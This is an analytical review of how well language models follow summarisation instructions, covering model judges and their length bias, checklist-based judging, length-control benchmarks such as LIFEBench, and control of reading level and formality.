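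Llama-2-13B put the five systems in the right order, although its scores for individual summaries were almost unrelated to people's scores. Averaging over 100 requests can cancel out a lot of random error, and five systems form only ten pairs, so some judges will get a perfect order partly by luck. A high system-level correlation is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell whether a particular summary complied.

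Liu and colleagues considered the best judge to be the March version of GPT-4, comparing two summaries at a time. Its agreement with human raters on overall quality was 0.277, compared with 0.443 among the raters. The November version ranked individual summaries better, so the gap may already have been smaller by the end of 2023.

The weakness matters to anyone who wants to generate several summaries and keep the best one. When GPT-4 chose from the five summaries of each article, its choices averaged 3.53 out of 5 in human ratings. Random choices would have averaged 3.26, but always choosing GPT-4's own summary would have averaged 3.97.

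Model judges were also worse at assessing irrelevant information than missing information. For the March version of GPT-4, the summary-level correlation was 0.44 for missing information and 0.21 for irrelevant information. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlations were 0.28 and −0.08.

### The longer summary wins

Liu and colleagues next used GPT-4 to compare other models' summaries with its own, and it rated those from Llama-2 models higher. This result was suspicious because the Llama-2 models had been poor judges and their summaries were much longer than GPT-4's.

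To test for length bias, the researchers measured how well a rule that always prefers the longer summary agreed with human raters and with GPT-4. On overall quality, the rule's agreement was 0.11 with human raters and 0.30 with GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed slightly more with this rule, which ignores the content of summaries, than with human raters.

Some preference for length is reasonable. A longer summary has room to leave out less, but it also has more room for padding. People's rankings fit this pattern, as they agreed with the rule on missing information (0.30) and tended to disagree with it on irrelevant information (−0.27). For GPT-4, both figures were positive, at 0.25 and 0.10, so it tended to favour longer summaries even when it was supposed to penalise padding. (The published table appears to have the labels for missing and irrelevant information the wrong way round. The figures here follow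 the reading that fits the paper's other results.)

When Liu and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the Llama-2 models lost their lead. Llama-2-70B won 30% of its pairs and lost 50%. Only a newer version of GPT-4 still beat the original. Each comparison used only about 20 pairs, so the exact percentages mean little, but we would expect this change if length had driven the earlier result. Anyone who uses a judge to compare summarisers should at least report the length of their summaries.

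The researchers later extended the test to 41 judges, in a leaderboard called InstruSumEval. They kept only the 411 of 1,000 summary pairs on which all raters had preferred the same summary, and showed each judge every pair in both orders. Among the best judges of mid-2024, GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose the summary the raters preferred about 80% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 78% of the time. Llama-2-7B did so 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

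A consistent judge was not always accurate. Tulu-2-7B, a small open model, made the same choice in 93% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, but only 58% of its choices were correct. *ReIFE* (2024) includes InstruSum in a wider test of judges on four datasets, and Lee and colleagues cite it as evidence that accuracy depends strongly on both the model and the judging method.

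### Have newer judges closed the gap?

Newer judges are better, but most of the evidence comes from tests on general instructions, so we can't say whether a 2026 model would match people on InstruSum. The largest recent test, Pan, Lin and colleagues' *RubricEval* (March 2026), has 3,486 items. For each item, a judge reads an instruction and a response, then decides whether the response meets a single given requirement.

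Pan and colleagues used models to produce most of the labels. Four judges first assessed each response against its full list of requirements, and the researchers discarded every requirement all four agreed on. The judges then reconsidered the disputed requirements one at a time. The ones they now agreed on became the easy set. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The requirements these two models agreed on became the hard set.

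The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of compliant responses a judge accepts and the share of non-compliant responses it rejects. A judge that always accepts would score 50%. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks use as a judge, scored 84% on the easy set but only 56% on the hard one. On the hard set, GPT-5.1 scored 72%, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and o3 85%. Newer models were not always better, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 56%.

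The hard set contains only cases that had divided other judges, so 56% is not GPT-4o's accuracy in ordinary use. o3's score is probably too high because it helped make the labels. The labels are also imperfect. Two people who checked a sample of 160 agreed with 85% of the labels, so a score of 83% may be close to the most that this test can measure.

Results on ordinary cases look much better. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (January 2026), GPT-4o-mini assessed one constraint at a time, and its agreement with human experts was 0.82. *SEQUOR* (May 2026) concludes that models can reliably judge whether an answer meets a constraint, but its test answers came from models that were told either to satisfy the constraint or to violate it. Pan and colleagues avoided such artificial failures because they may not resemble the mistakes models make when trying to comply.

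High accuracy can also hide missed violations. In Lee and colleagues' test, the responses fully met 555 of 653 constraints. The judges, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled between 77% and 86% of the constraints correctly. A program that printed "yes" every time would have scored 85%, and only three of the 11 setups beat it, each by less than one percentage point. The judges recognised some violations, but they were much less accurate on violations than on compliance. They were worst on constraints that a response had only partly met, which they more often counted as met.

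Judges also changed some verdicts when they assessed the same response again. Each judge assessed each response five times, with some randomness in its output. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning changed its label at least once for 3% of constraints, GPT-5.2 with reasoning for 15%, and the small model Llama 3.2 3B for 35%.

### Do judges share the blind spots of the models they grade?

A model that can't write a focused summary may also be unable to recognise one. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that a model that is weak at a task can be a less valid judge of it, even if comparing answers is easier than writing them. The problem could be worse when the judge and the writer come from the same model family. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT judge may give high marks to GPT text with clinical errors because both models lack the knowledge to spot them.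 *Pramana* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The evidence from summarisation is mixed. In InstruSum, padding was the hardest thing both for models to avoid and for judges to assess, which fits the objection. But people also agreed less about padding than about omissions, so the question itself may be part of the difficulty. Writing skill also doesn't always predict judging skill, since text-davinci-003 wrote better summaries than GPT-3.5 Turbo but was the worse judge.

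In riSum, when a judge from the PaLM 2 family disagreed with people about the best summary, it picked one from a PaLM model about 72% of the time. This is only weak evidence of favouritism, because two of the three candidates came from PaLM models, so a random choice would pick one 67% of the time. The evidence was much clearer for ROUGE with PaLM references, which picked a PaLM summary in 93% of such cases, probably because models from one family use similar wording.

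Pan and colleagues have some evidence that model judges don't widely share errors. They had people label 506 cases on which model judges had disagreed. When their own four judges, from several model families, all agreed on one of these cases, they matched the human label 96.6% of the time. They would have agreed on the wrong verdict more often if the families shared most of their errors. When the four disagreed, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time, so a split verdict is a good reason to ask a person. But the main RubricEval test leaves out every requirement on which the judges agreed at the start, so it can't reveal a mistake that all of them make.

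*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (September 2026) shows that having the judge work out its own answer first can lock in the judge's mistakes. The evidence comes from four small programming tasks, and the effect did not always appear.

### Narrow questions and the right passage

A more promising remedy is a checklist of narrow yes/no questions. For the union summary, the questions might be whether each sentence reports an objection, whether the union made that objection, and whether the summary leaves out the employer's offer. A program can check the length. Unlike an overall score, the checklist makes the judge look explicitly for padding.

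How the judge receives the questions matters. Pan and colleagues compared giving a judge the whole checklist at once with asking each question separately. They also tested whether having the judge explain its reasoning first helped. The figures are again balanced accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole checklist, with reasoning | 70.4% | 69.9% |
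| One question at a time, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One question at a time, with reasoning | 82.2% | 77.4% |

Reasoning helped here, unlike in riSum, perhaps because the judges were newer or the questions narrower. The choice of judge also mattered less with the slower method of asking separate questions with reasoning. When three judges scored the same model's responses against the whole checklist at once without reasoning, the compliance rate ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. With the slower method, it ranged from 62% to 74%. Two published compliance rates can therefore differ by ten points or more only because the researchers used different judges.

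Some questions are hard to judge even when they are asked separately. Pan and colleagues analysed four judges by type of requirement, and three were less accurate than usual on whether a response kept to its topic, which is what a content constraint on a summary requires. A checklist also misses any problem that its questions don't cover.

The judge also needs the right text. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) had models draft documents with separate constraints for each section. People then labelled 305 constraint-text pairs and found 78 violations. The researchers gave judges either the full request and the whole document or only the passage the constraint applied to.

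| Judge and text shown | Violations caught (of 78) | Compliant texts rejected (of 227) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, whole document | 10 | 3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, relevant passage | 33 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, whole document | 4 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, relevant passage | 49 | 96 |

When given the whole document, both judges, Gemma and Qwen, accepted almost every text. Showing them the relevant passage helped a lot, but Gemma still missed more than half of the violations, and Qwen rejected 42% of the compliant texts. Goldstein and colleagues think judges given a whole document mostly fail to find the relevant passage.

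A summary is usually short enough for a judge to read in full, so the search problem is more likely to arise with the source text. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that about a tenth of the source gave the judge almost all the benefit of the full text. What the judge saw mattered more than which judge was used, across three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had seen the user's request but not the constraints, it followed instructions less well than before.

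## How close do models come to a requested length?

In 2023, writing to a requested length was one of the things language models did worst, even though a user can state the length as a number and a checker can count the result. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (Sun, Tian et al., 2023) tested models on five kinds of controlled generation and found them weakest at paraphrasing a sentence to fit a given grammatical structure and at numerical planning, which means writing an exact number of words, syllables, sentences or paragraphs.

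In the word-counting task, the model received the start of a sentence and had to complete it with exactly N more words, ending in a given word. For example, if the model had to continue "This is a story about a young girl's" with five words ending in "town", "redemption in a small town" would pass. N ranged from 2 to 10, with 100 sentences for each value of N.

ChatGPT wrote the right number of words 41% of the time and used the right last word 74% of the time. It did both in 36% of cases, compared with 60% for GPT-2, an older and much smaller model trained for this task. ChatGPT was typically off by only about two words, but its success rate fell from above 60% for five-word requests to about 40% for six-word requests. Giving it three worked examples lowered its word-count accuracy from 41% to 37%, apparently because it imitated the length of the examples. When given keywords to use in a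 sentence, ChatGPT included 97% of them.

Sun and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way models write, one token after another without revising earlier ones. A writer who must end on "town" at the fifth word has to plan the other four. Tokens are often only parts of words, but Sun and colleagues doubt that this is the main obstacle, because tokens usually mark where a new word starts.

This is a harsh test for summarisation. Few users who ask for 60 words would mind getting 58, so for longer texts it is more useful to measure how far the output is from the requested length.

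### Scoring a near miss

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tested how well 26 models follow length instructions. The benchmark has 360 items: 120 open questions, 120 creative writing tasks, 80 reasoning problems and 40 documents to summarise. Half are in English and half in Chinese. Each item comes with ten target lengths, which double from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, for Chinese), and each target is given as an exact length, a maximum and a minimum. This makes 10,800 requests per model.

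The basic measure is the length deviation:

LD = (output length − target length) / target length

Averages of this number can mislead. If a model writes nothing for one 64-word target and 128 words for another, its deviations are −100% and +100%, which average to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore convert each deviation into a score from 0 to 100. For exact targets, the score is:

100 × e^(5 × LD) if the output is too short

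100 × e^(−2 × LD) if the output is on target or too long

Suppose the target is 100 words. An output of 120 words has a deviation of 0.2 and scores 67. An output of 80 words has a deviation of −0.2 and scores 37, the same as an output of 150 words. For "at most" and "at least" requests, all compliant outputs score 100, and the others lose points by the same formulas.

(One example in the longer version of the paper, *LIFEBench* (2025), doesn't fit these formulas. It gives a score of 22.3 for a text 50% too long, which should score 36.8. A factor of 3 instead of 2 would produce 22.3, so there is some doubt about which factor the published scores used.)

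Zhang and colleagues penalise shortfall more than excess because a user can delete extra text but would have to write missing text. This is reasonable for an essay or a novel, and *LARFT* (2026), a paper on training models to follow length instructions, also penalises shortfall more in its score for long texts. I think the argument is weaker for summaries.

An 80-word summary that covers every requested point is usually fine, but a 120-word one may not fit the space, and someone then has to decide what to cut.

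The choice of scoring formula also affects the rankings. On exact targets, Qwen3-32B missed by 19% on average and scored 57.6, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed by 28% and scored 60.0. Qwen3-32B tended to write too little and Gemini too much, so the formulas probably account for part of Gemini's lead.

### Short and long targets

On exact targets, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. These are the scores for the three that did better and for three others, at five of the ten targets.

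| Model | 16 words | 64 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 | All ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 87.9 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 58.0 | 70.6 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 74.4 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 72.2 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.2 | 69.4 | 65.2 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 47.7 |
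| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | 51.3 | 32.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 38.1 |

The low averages come partly from long targets that hardly matter for summaries. When the target was 8,192 words, GPT-4o's outputs averaged roughly 1,150 words, or 86% below the target. The scoring exaggerates this drop because it penalises outputs that are too short more heavily than those that are too long. Under the milder formula for outputs that are too long, a miss of that size would score about 18 instead of 1.6, though the failure is severe either way. Some models also stopped early or refused to write the text, in more than 10% of cases on average at the longest target.

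The 64-word target is closer to the 60-word summary of the union's objections. At that length, 18 of the 26 models missed by 10% to 25% on average, or about 6 to 16 words. o3-mini missed by 4%, or two to three words. These figures cover all four tasks and both languages, and many models overshot more in Chinese. At the 32-word target, for example, GPT-4o mini's outputs were on average 3% too long in English and 38% too long in Chinese.

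### How often do models break a word limit?

Models seem much better at keeping to a maximum than at hitting an exact length. On "at most" requests, 19 of the 26 models scored above 90, and GPT-4o scored 97.0. But a model can get full marks on a high limit even if the limit has no effect on its output. GPT-4o scored 100 for "at most 8,192 words" and 1.6 for exactly 8,192, probably because it rarely writes that much.

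Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, set limits that were harder to meet by accident. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each answered 802 general prompts, which were not specifically requests for summaries, with no length limit. The shortest answer's length then became the limit for that prompt, and exceeding it by even one word counted as a violation.

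| Model | Outputs over the limit | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 187 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 46.1% | 182 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 39.0% | 180 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 183 |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 158 |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.2% | 154 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.0% | 145 |

The small Llama model kept to the length limit far more often than GPT-4 Turbo, so this skill doesn't simply improve with general ability. GPT-4 Turbo broke limits above 200 words especially often, according to the earlier version of the paper, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024).

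The three original answers to each prompt, written without the limit, serve as a baseline. Only the shortest met the limit (apart from ties), so about two-thirds of the original answers broke it. When the same three models were told the limit, they broke it about one-third of the time on average. The instruction therefore roughly halved the violations, though most users would not call this following a word limit.

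GPT-4o's violation rate of 39% and its LIFEBench score of 97.0 do not necessarily conflict, because the two studies used different versions of the model and different limits, and LIFEBench gives nearly full marks for a near miss. If every output ran 1.5% over its limit, the violation rate would be 100% and the LIFEBench score would still be 97. The violation rate is the relevant figure when the limit is strict, as with a form that accepts at most 60 words.

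### Why did summaries do worst?

In LIFEBench, 19 of the 26 models scored lowest on summarisation when given an exact target length. Summarisation scores were especially low for short targets, the lengths people are most likely to want.

The documents were unusually long, at 10,000 to 15,000 words each. The English ones were scientific papers, book extracts, government reports, meeting transcripts and Wikipedia articles. Summarising 10,000 words in 16 is hard for anyone, and a model that tries to cover all the main points will tend to exceed that length. At the other extreme, a summary of 8,192 words would shorten its source by less than half.

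Summarisation had the longest inputs in the benchmark, so the main results can't separate the effect of summarising from the effect of reading a long text. Zhang and colleagues tried to do this by cutting 16 texts to three lengths (under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000, and over 5,000) and having the models continue them. Scores fell markedly with longer inputs for 21 of the 26 models, by up to 13.6 points. But continuing a text is a different task from summarising it, and according to the appendix, longer inputs helped models somewhat with long targets because they provided more material.

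*Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (Retkowski and Waibel, 2025) found that input length had little to do with how far summaries missed their target length. Llama-3-8B summarised video transcripts that ranged from a few hundred words to over ten thousand, with targets of 25 to 200 words. The model could read only about 7,000 tokens, though, so the researchers had to cut the longest transcripts. Another model they tested, Gemma-2-9B, repeated itself endlessly on inputs above about 3,000 words.

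The sample is also small. Each model's summarisation score at a given target is based on 40 outputs, one per document, and only 20 of them are in English. Chance is an unlikely explanation because 19 models showed the same weakness, but they all summarised the same 40 documents. The result is good evidence that models struggle to hit a requested length when they summarise very long documents, but weak evidence of how well they would do with a 600-word news article.

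### Do models know how long their own text is?

To hit a target length, a writer needs some idea of how much they have already written. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can estimate this by telling them to end each response with its actual word count and not to repeat the target. They used 60 LIFEBench items, with targets from 128 to 8,192 words.

Most models wrote too much for the shorter targets and too little for the longer ones. The word counts they reported were closer to the target than the real counts were, so a model that had written too little tended to overstate its length. GLM-4-9B reported the requested number whether or not its text was that long. A line such as "Word count: 60" at the end of a summary is therefore unreliable.

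o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported their lengths more accurately than most and also came closer to the targets. This fits the idea that poor awareness of length causes the misses, but it doesn't prove it, because a generally stronger model might be better at both. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, make a similar argument from a different test. They found that models often misjudge the length of a text they are given, and they blame this for poor length control.

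Models can track length to some extent while they write. In another experiment, they had to insert a marker after every 100 words. Most kept the gaps close to 100 words in shorter texts, and o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning did so at every length. Qwen2.5-7B's gaps ranged from 50 to 800 words.

Reasoning models can also count before they answer. Zhang and colleagues read the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that it wrote a draft, counted the words and revised the draft if the count was wrong. This helped somewhat with a 16-word target but failed with long targets, where counting word by word is slow and prone to error.

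The paper concludes that reasoning models do best, but its own scores are more mixed. Six models appear in versions with and without reasoning:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.1 | 57.7 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 48.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 54.3 | 47.7 |

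Reasoning clearly helped two of the models, made little difference to two, and was associated with lower scores for the other two. o3-mini's large lead must therefore have an additional cause, such as its training.

### Sentences, words, tokens and characters

Users can also state a length in other units, and the choice of unit matters a great deal. Retkowski and Waibel had Llama-3-8B summarise the same 19,299 video transcripts to targets in five units. For words, tokens and characters, a summary complied if it was within 10% of the target. For sentences and bullet points, it had to match the target exactly, which is not really stricter, because 10% of eight sentences is less than one sentence.

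| Target | Compliance rate | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sentences | 98.6% | 3.0 sentences |
| 8 sentences | 84.6% | 7.9 sentences |
| 8 bullet points | 98.8% | 8.0 bullet points |
| 50 words | 79.7% | 50 words |
| 100 words | 84.0% | 98 words |
| 200 words | 26.8% | 170 words |
| 50 tokens | 0.8% | 136 tokens |
| 200 tokens | 24.1% | 218 tokens |
| 150 characters | 7.0% | 269 characters |
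| 500 characters | 26.4% | 479 characters |

A model can produce text in tokens without being able to count them, which may help explain the result for tokens. Its training data also probably contains few texts labelled with their length in tokens, because people often write about word counts but rarely about token counts.

The number of sentences in a summary is a poor guide to its overall length. One-sentence summaries averaged 50 words and three-sentence summaries averaged 92, while the sentences in eight-sentence summaries averaged 22 words each. A model that behaved like this would give the user three sentences on the union's objections but go well over the 60-word limit.

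Adjectives gave even less control. With no length instruction, summaries averaged 162 words. "Brief" reduced this to 136 and "short" to 127, while "long" raised it to 343. A user who wants a particular length is better off giving a number.

Models may drift towards a habitual length, but this can't fully explain why they miss their targets. Summaries were far too long for a 50-token target and too short for a 200-word target, so both moved towards the 162 words the model wrote by default. But requests for 150 words produced 137 on average, which is further from the default than the target was.

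Five other small models had similar trouble with character and token targets, but their results on word targets varied widely. For a 100-word target, the compliance rate was 96% for Llama-3.1-8B, 50% for Gemma-2-9B and 30% for Mistral-Nemo. One small model's results are therefore weak evidence of how another will perform.

A text's word count depends on the counter used. Most people would count six words in "The union's ten-day strike didn't end." The LIFEBench counter splits "ten-day" and gets seven. Yuan and colleagues' counter keeps "ten-day" together but splits "union's" and "didn't", and gets eight. Retkowski and Waibel's counter splits all three and gets nine. Ordinary prose has fewer hyphens and apostrophes, so the counts usually differ much less, but the difference could still decide whether a summary close to a strict limit meets it.

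### Corrections that need no training

Since the model counts badly, one solution is to have a program count instead. Retkowski and Waibel tested four ways to improve length control without changing the model.

The simplest fix is to convert the target into a unit the model handles better. Words in the model's summaries took up about 6.3 characters each, so a request for 150 characters became a request for 24 words. Another fix is to ask for a different length from the one wanted. The model wrote too little when asked for 200 words, so the researchers asked for 250. An earlier team had made a similar adjustment by hand, asking for 25 words when it wanted 50.

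The other two methods use a program to measure the length of the finished summaries. In one, the program picks the closest of several attempts. In the other, it prompts the model to revise a summary that missed the target. The table gives compliance rates, again counting summaries within 10% of the target.

| Method | 50 words | 200 words | 150 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 79.7% | 26.8% | 7.0% |
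| Convert characters to words | – | – | 52.1% |
| Ask for an adjusted number | 79.7% | 49.5% | – |
| Keep the closest of three | 98.5% | 53.1% | 17.4% |
| Revise once | 97.6% | 57.0% | 18.6% |
| Keep the closest of three, then revise the same way | 100.0% | 87.8% | 46.8% |
| Convert to words and keep the closest | – | – | 83.7% |

Choosing the best of several attempts works only if some of them come near the target, so it did little for 150-character requests until the researchers also converted the request from characters to words. Revision helps even when the first attempt is far off. After five revisions, 92.8% of the 200-word summaries complied, and the rate was 99.6% when the program also chose the best of three attempts at every step.

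Adjusting the requested number is easy, but it can reduce compliance. For a 100-word summary, the researchers' formula asked for 113 words, and compliance fell from 84.0% to 61.7% because the original request had worked well. The right adjustment also depends on the model, so anyone using this method would have to measure it again after switching models.

The corrected summaries seemed about as good as the originals. GPT-4o judged them better in 50% to 54% of comparisons for three of the methods and in 62% for conversion to words. The researchers did not test faithfulness separately, so revising a summary to reach 200 words may add unsupported details. The main drawback is extra computing, since several attempts and revisions multiply the amount of text the model writes.

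### How far do these results apply to models of 2026?

The newest models in these studies date from the spring of 2025, and those Yuan and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024. Today's leading models may do much better, especially if they can run a program to count their words. But high scores on IFEval don't show that they do, because its length instructions mostly set a minimum or maximum, which is easier to meet than an exact number.

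Comparisons with newer work need care because researchers have changed the test. LARFT uses LIFEBench only for targets under 4,000 words, which removes the hardest cases. *Length Value Model* (2026) keeps the tasks but states every target in tokens, and warns that its scores aren't comparable with the original ones. The phrasing of a request also complicates comparisons, and *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) examines this for exact counts.

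## Can models write to a requested reading level or style?

A program can count words, but "plain language" and "a twelve-year-old's reading level" have no obvious unit. Researchers usually borrow one from American schools. The most common measure, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, using only two averages:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

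A text at grade 6 should suit an American sixth-grader, who is eleven or twelve years old.

The sentence "The hospital opened on Saturday afternoon" has six words and 13 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 13/6 − 15.59 = 12.3, the last year of high school. "The judge will stay the writ" also has six words but only six syllables, so its grade is −1.5, below kindergarten. But most seven-year-olds would understand the first sentence, and many adults would struggle with the second.

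Single sentences give extreme results because one long word changes the average so much, and people normally apply the formula to whole passages. Even then, it doesn't measure whether readers know a word, whether the text explains it, or whether one sentence follows from another. It is also easy to satisfy, since cutting every 30-word sentence in half lowers the grade by almost six even if the words stay the same.

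### Aiming for grade 6

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, gave 25 models 533 common health questions, such as how to quit smoking, and asked for answers at grade 6 with no medical jargon. They also checked whether the answers still contained the right information. GPT-4.1 wrote a multiple-choice question from each reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini had to solve it using the tested model's answer. Accuracy is the share of questions it got right. These are some of the results for questions that asked for advice:

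| Model | Reading grade (target 6) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.84 | 61.6% |
| o4-mini | 3.10 | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.30 | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.26 | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.79 | 81.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.95 | 81.3% |

Qiu and colleagues write that models often overshot the requested complexity, but in their own results most models wrote more simply than requested. Fifteen of the 25 averaged below grade 6 on all four types of question. A patient may not mind a simpler answer, unless it leaves something out. Qwen2.5-32B gave the simplest advice and had the lowest accuracy, but o4-mini's advice was almost as simple and its accuracy was close to the best.

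Comparing the same model with and without the request is more informative. For Qwen2.5-7B, asking for grade 6 lowered the reading grade of its advice from 7.9 to 3.6 and its accuracy from 85.5% to 69.8%. Accuracy also fell on the other three types of question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the grade fell from 7.6 to 5.2, but accuracy barely changed, from 72.3% to 73.0%. The request can therefore reduce accuracy in one model but not in another of about the same size.

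The researchers also trained small models to write at a grade 6 reading level and avoid jargon. Training roughly halved the share of medical terms in Llama-3.1-8B's advice compared with prompting alone, but accuracy dropped to 64.8%. For example, in an answer about cholesterol drugs, the trained model named statins but lumped several other drug classes together in one vague sentence.

Qiu and colleagues asked four models to write at fifth-grade, middle-school, high-school and college level, which they equated with grades 6, 9, 12 and 15. The measured grades were consistently below the targets, and the gap was largest at the higher levels. The text tended to get harder as the target rose, but the rank correlation between requested and measured grade was only 0.34 to 0.57. The models were also poor at classifying high-school and college text, which may be part of the reason for the shortfall.

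*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o* (Bhojwani, Kain and Xu, 2026) is one of the few tests of reading-level control on summaries. Its target was a Flesch Reading Ease score of at least 90, which means very simple prose. The score is calculated from average sentence length and average syllables per word, and it rises as text gets easier. Of about 2,000 summaries of news articles, around 650 reached the target on the first attempt. The first prompt asked for sentences under 15 words, common words and active voice, but didn't mention the score. The result therefore shows how often GPT-4o writes very simple text when asked for simple language, but it is little evidence of how well the model can aim for a particular score.

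### Summaries that are harder than the original

A model's summary can be harder to read than its source if the prompt doesn't ask for plain language. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open models summarise more than 35,000 scientific abstracts, mostly from biology and medicine. They compared the results with very short summaries, usually one sentence, that researchers had written for the reference lists of their own articles. Higher numbers mean harder text in both the grade and Dale-Chall columns. The Dale-Chall formula relies heavily on whether words are familiar.

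| Text | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Words per sentence | Dale-Chall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 15.25 | 22.2 | 13.05 |
| Original abstracts | 16.17 | 26.0 | 13.65 |
| Llama 4 | 18.13 | 33.2 | 13.54 |
| Gemma 3 | 19.20 | 28.3 | 14.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.69 | 26.2 | 14.94 |
| Qwen3 | 22.94 | 24.6 | 15.94 |
| gpt-oss | 23.79 | 37.9 | 15.77 |

Lyu and Ke suspect that the models rely too much on specialist jargon, while human authors think about readers from outside the field. Sentence length also matters for gpt-oss. Its sentences were nearly 16 words longer than the human ones, which accounts for about six of the eight and a half grades between their scores. Qwen3's sentences were only slightly longer, so its high grade must come mostly from longer words.

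The prompt asked for expert bibliography notes of about a given length and didn't request plain language, so this isn't evidence that models ignore such requests. It does show that a short summary isn't automatically easy to read, and that users who want plain language should ask for it.

### Do the formulas match what readers think?

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with human ratings of 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. The summaries were written by experts or by GPT-3, and people had rated them from 1 to 5 for reading ease. The Flesch-Kincaid grade had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, and the best formula, Dale-Chall, had a correlation of 0.37. Five language models that rated the same summaries did better, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.56.

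The Flesch-Kincaid grade can be a poor measure of how hard a text is to read. One summary described a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, which it explained as "a very serious lung disease". Readers gave it 4.05 out of 5, but its grade was 13.9, which is college level. A text for children about wind turbines modelled on cottonwood leaves got a grade of 16.5. A medical abstract full of unexplained abbreviations such as GCDC got a grade of 10, because the formula counts a short abbreviation as an easy word.

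The study used only 60 summaries, so a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.4. All the texts were science summaries, and the formula would probably match human ratings better if the test included everything from picture books to contracts. The figures for the model judges may be slightly too high, since they come from the best of three prompts. But *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) also found, across five datasets, that model-based measures agreed with people better than formulas did, with rank correlations of up to 0.73.

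The earlier claims about reading level should therefore be interpreted more narrowly. An answer that Qiu and colleagues report at grade 4 has short words and short sentences, but a patient may not find it easy. Lyu and Ke's result is somewhat better supported, because four of the five models, all except Llama 4, also wrote harder text than the abstracts according to Dale-Chall. A program can check whether a summary meets a requested Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6, but not whether a twelve-year-old would understand the union's objections from it.

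### Who decides whether a text is formal?

Tone and formality have no equivalent of the school grade, so researchers mostly score them using classifiers trained on texts that people labelled as, say, formal or informal, a general model as a judge, or human raters. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, people rated how strongly texts expressed six emotions.

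The choice of scorer can determine the result. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) tested three formality scorers on sentences whose formality human annotators had agreed on. GPT-4o, used as a judge, was right 98.0% of the time, and one classifier was right 91.2% of the time. Another classifier labelled every informal sentence formal and was right only 17.5% of the time.

Judging degrees of formality is harder than judging those clear cases. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's formality scores for English texts correlated at 0.77 with human scores, nearly as high as the 0.81 between human raters. For Russian, the model's correlation with human scores was only 0.37. Each figure is based on only 30 texts.

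### Why "use positive language" is too easy

Models do very well when a request has only two possible outcomes. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B used the requested formal or informal register in 95.0% of translations, where chance would give 50%. (The test left out translations that showed neither register clearly.)

A high score for "use positive language" is much weaker evidence that a model follows the instruction, because there is no 50% baseline. If 95% of a model's texts are positive without the instruction, a compliance rate of 98% means that the instruction changed about three texts in a hundred. The test also passes both mildly pleasant and gushing paragraphs, so the score doesn't measure whether the model can control how positive its writing is.

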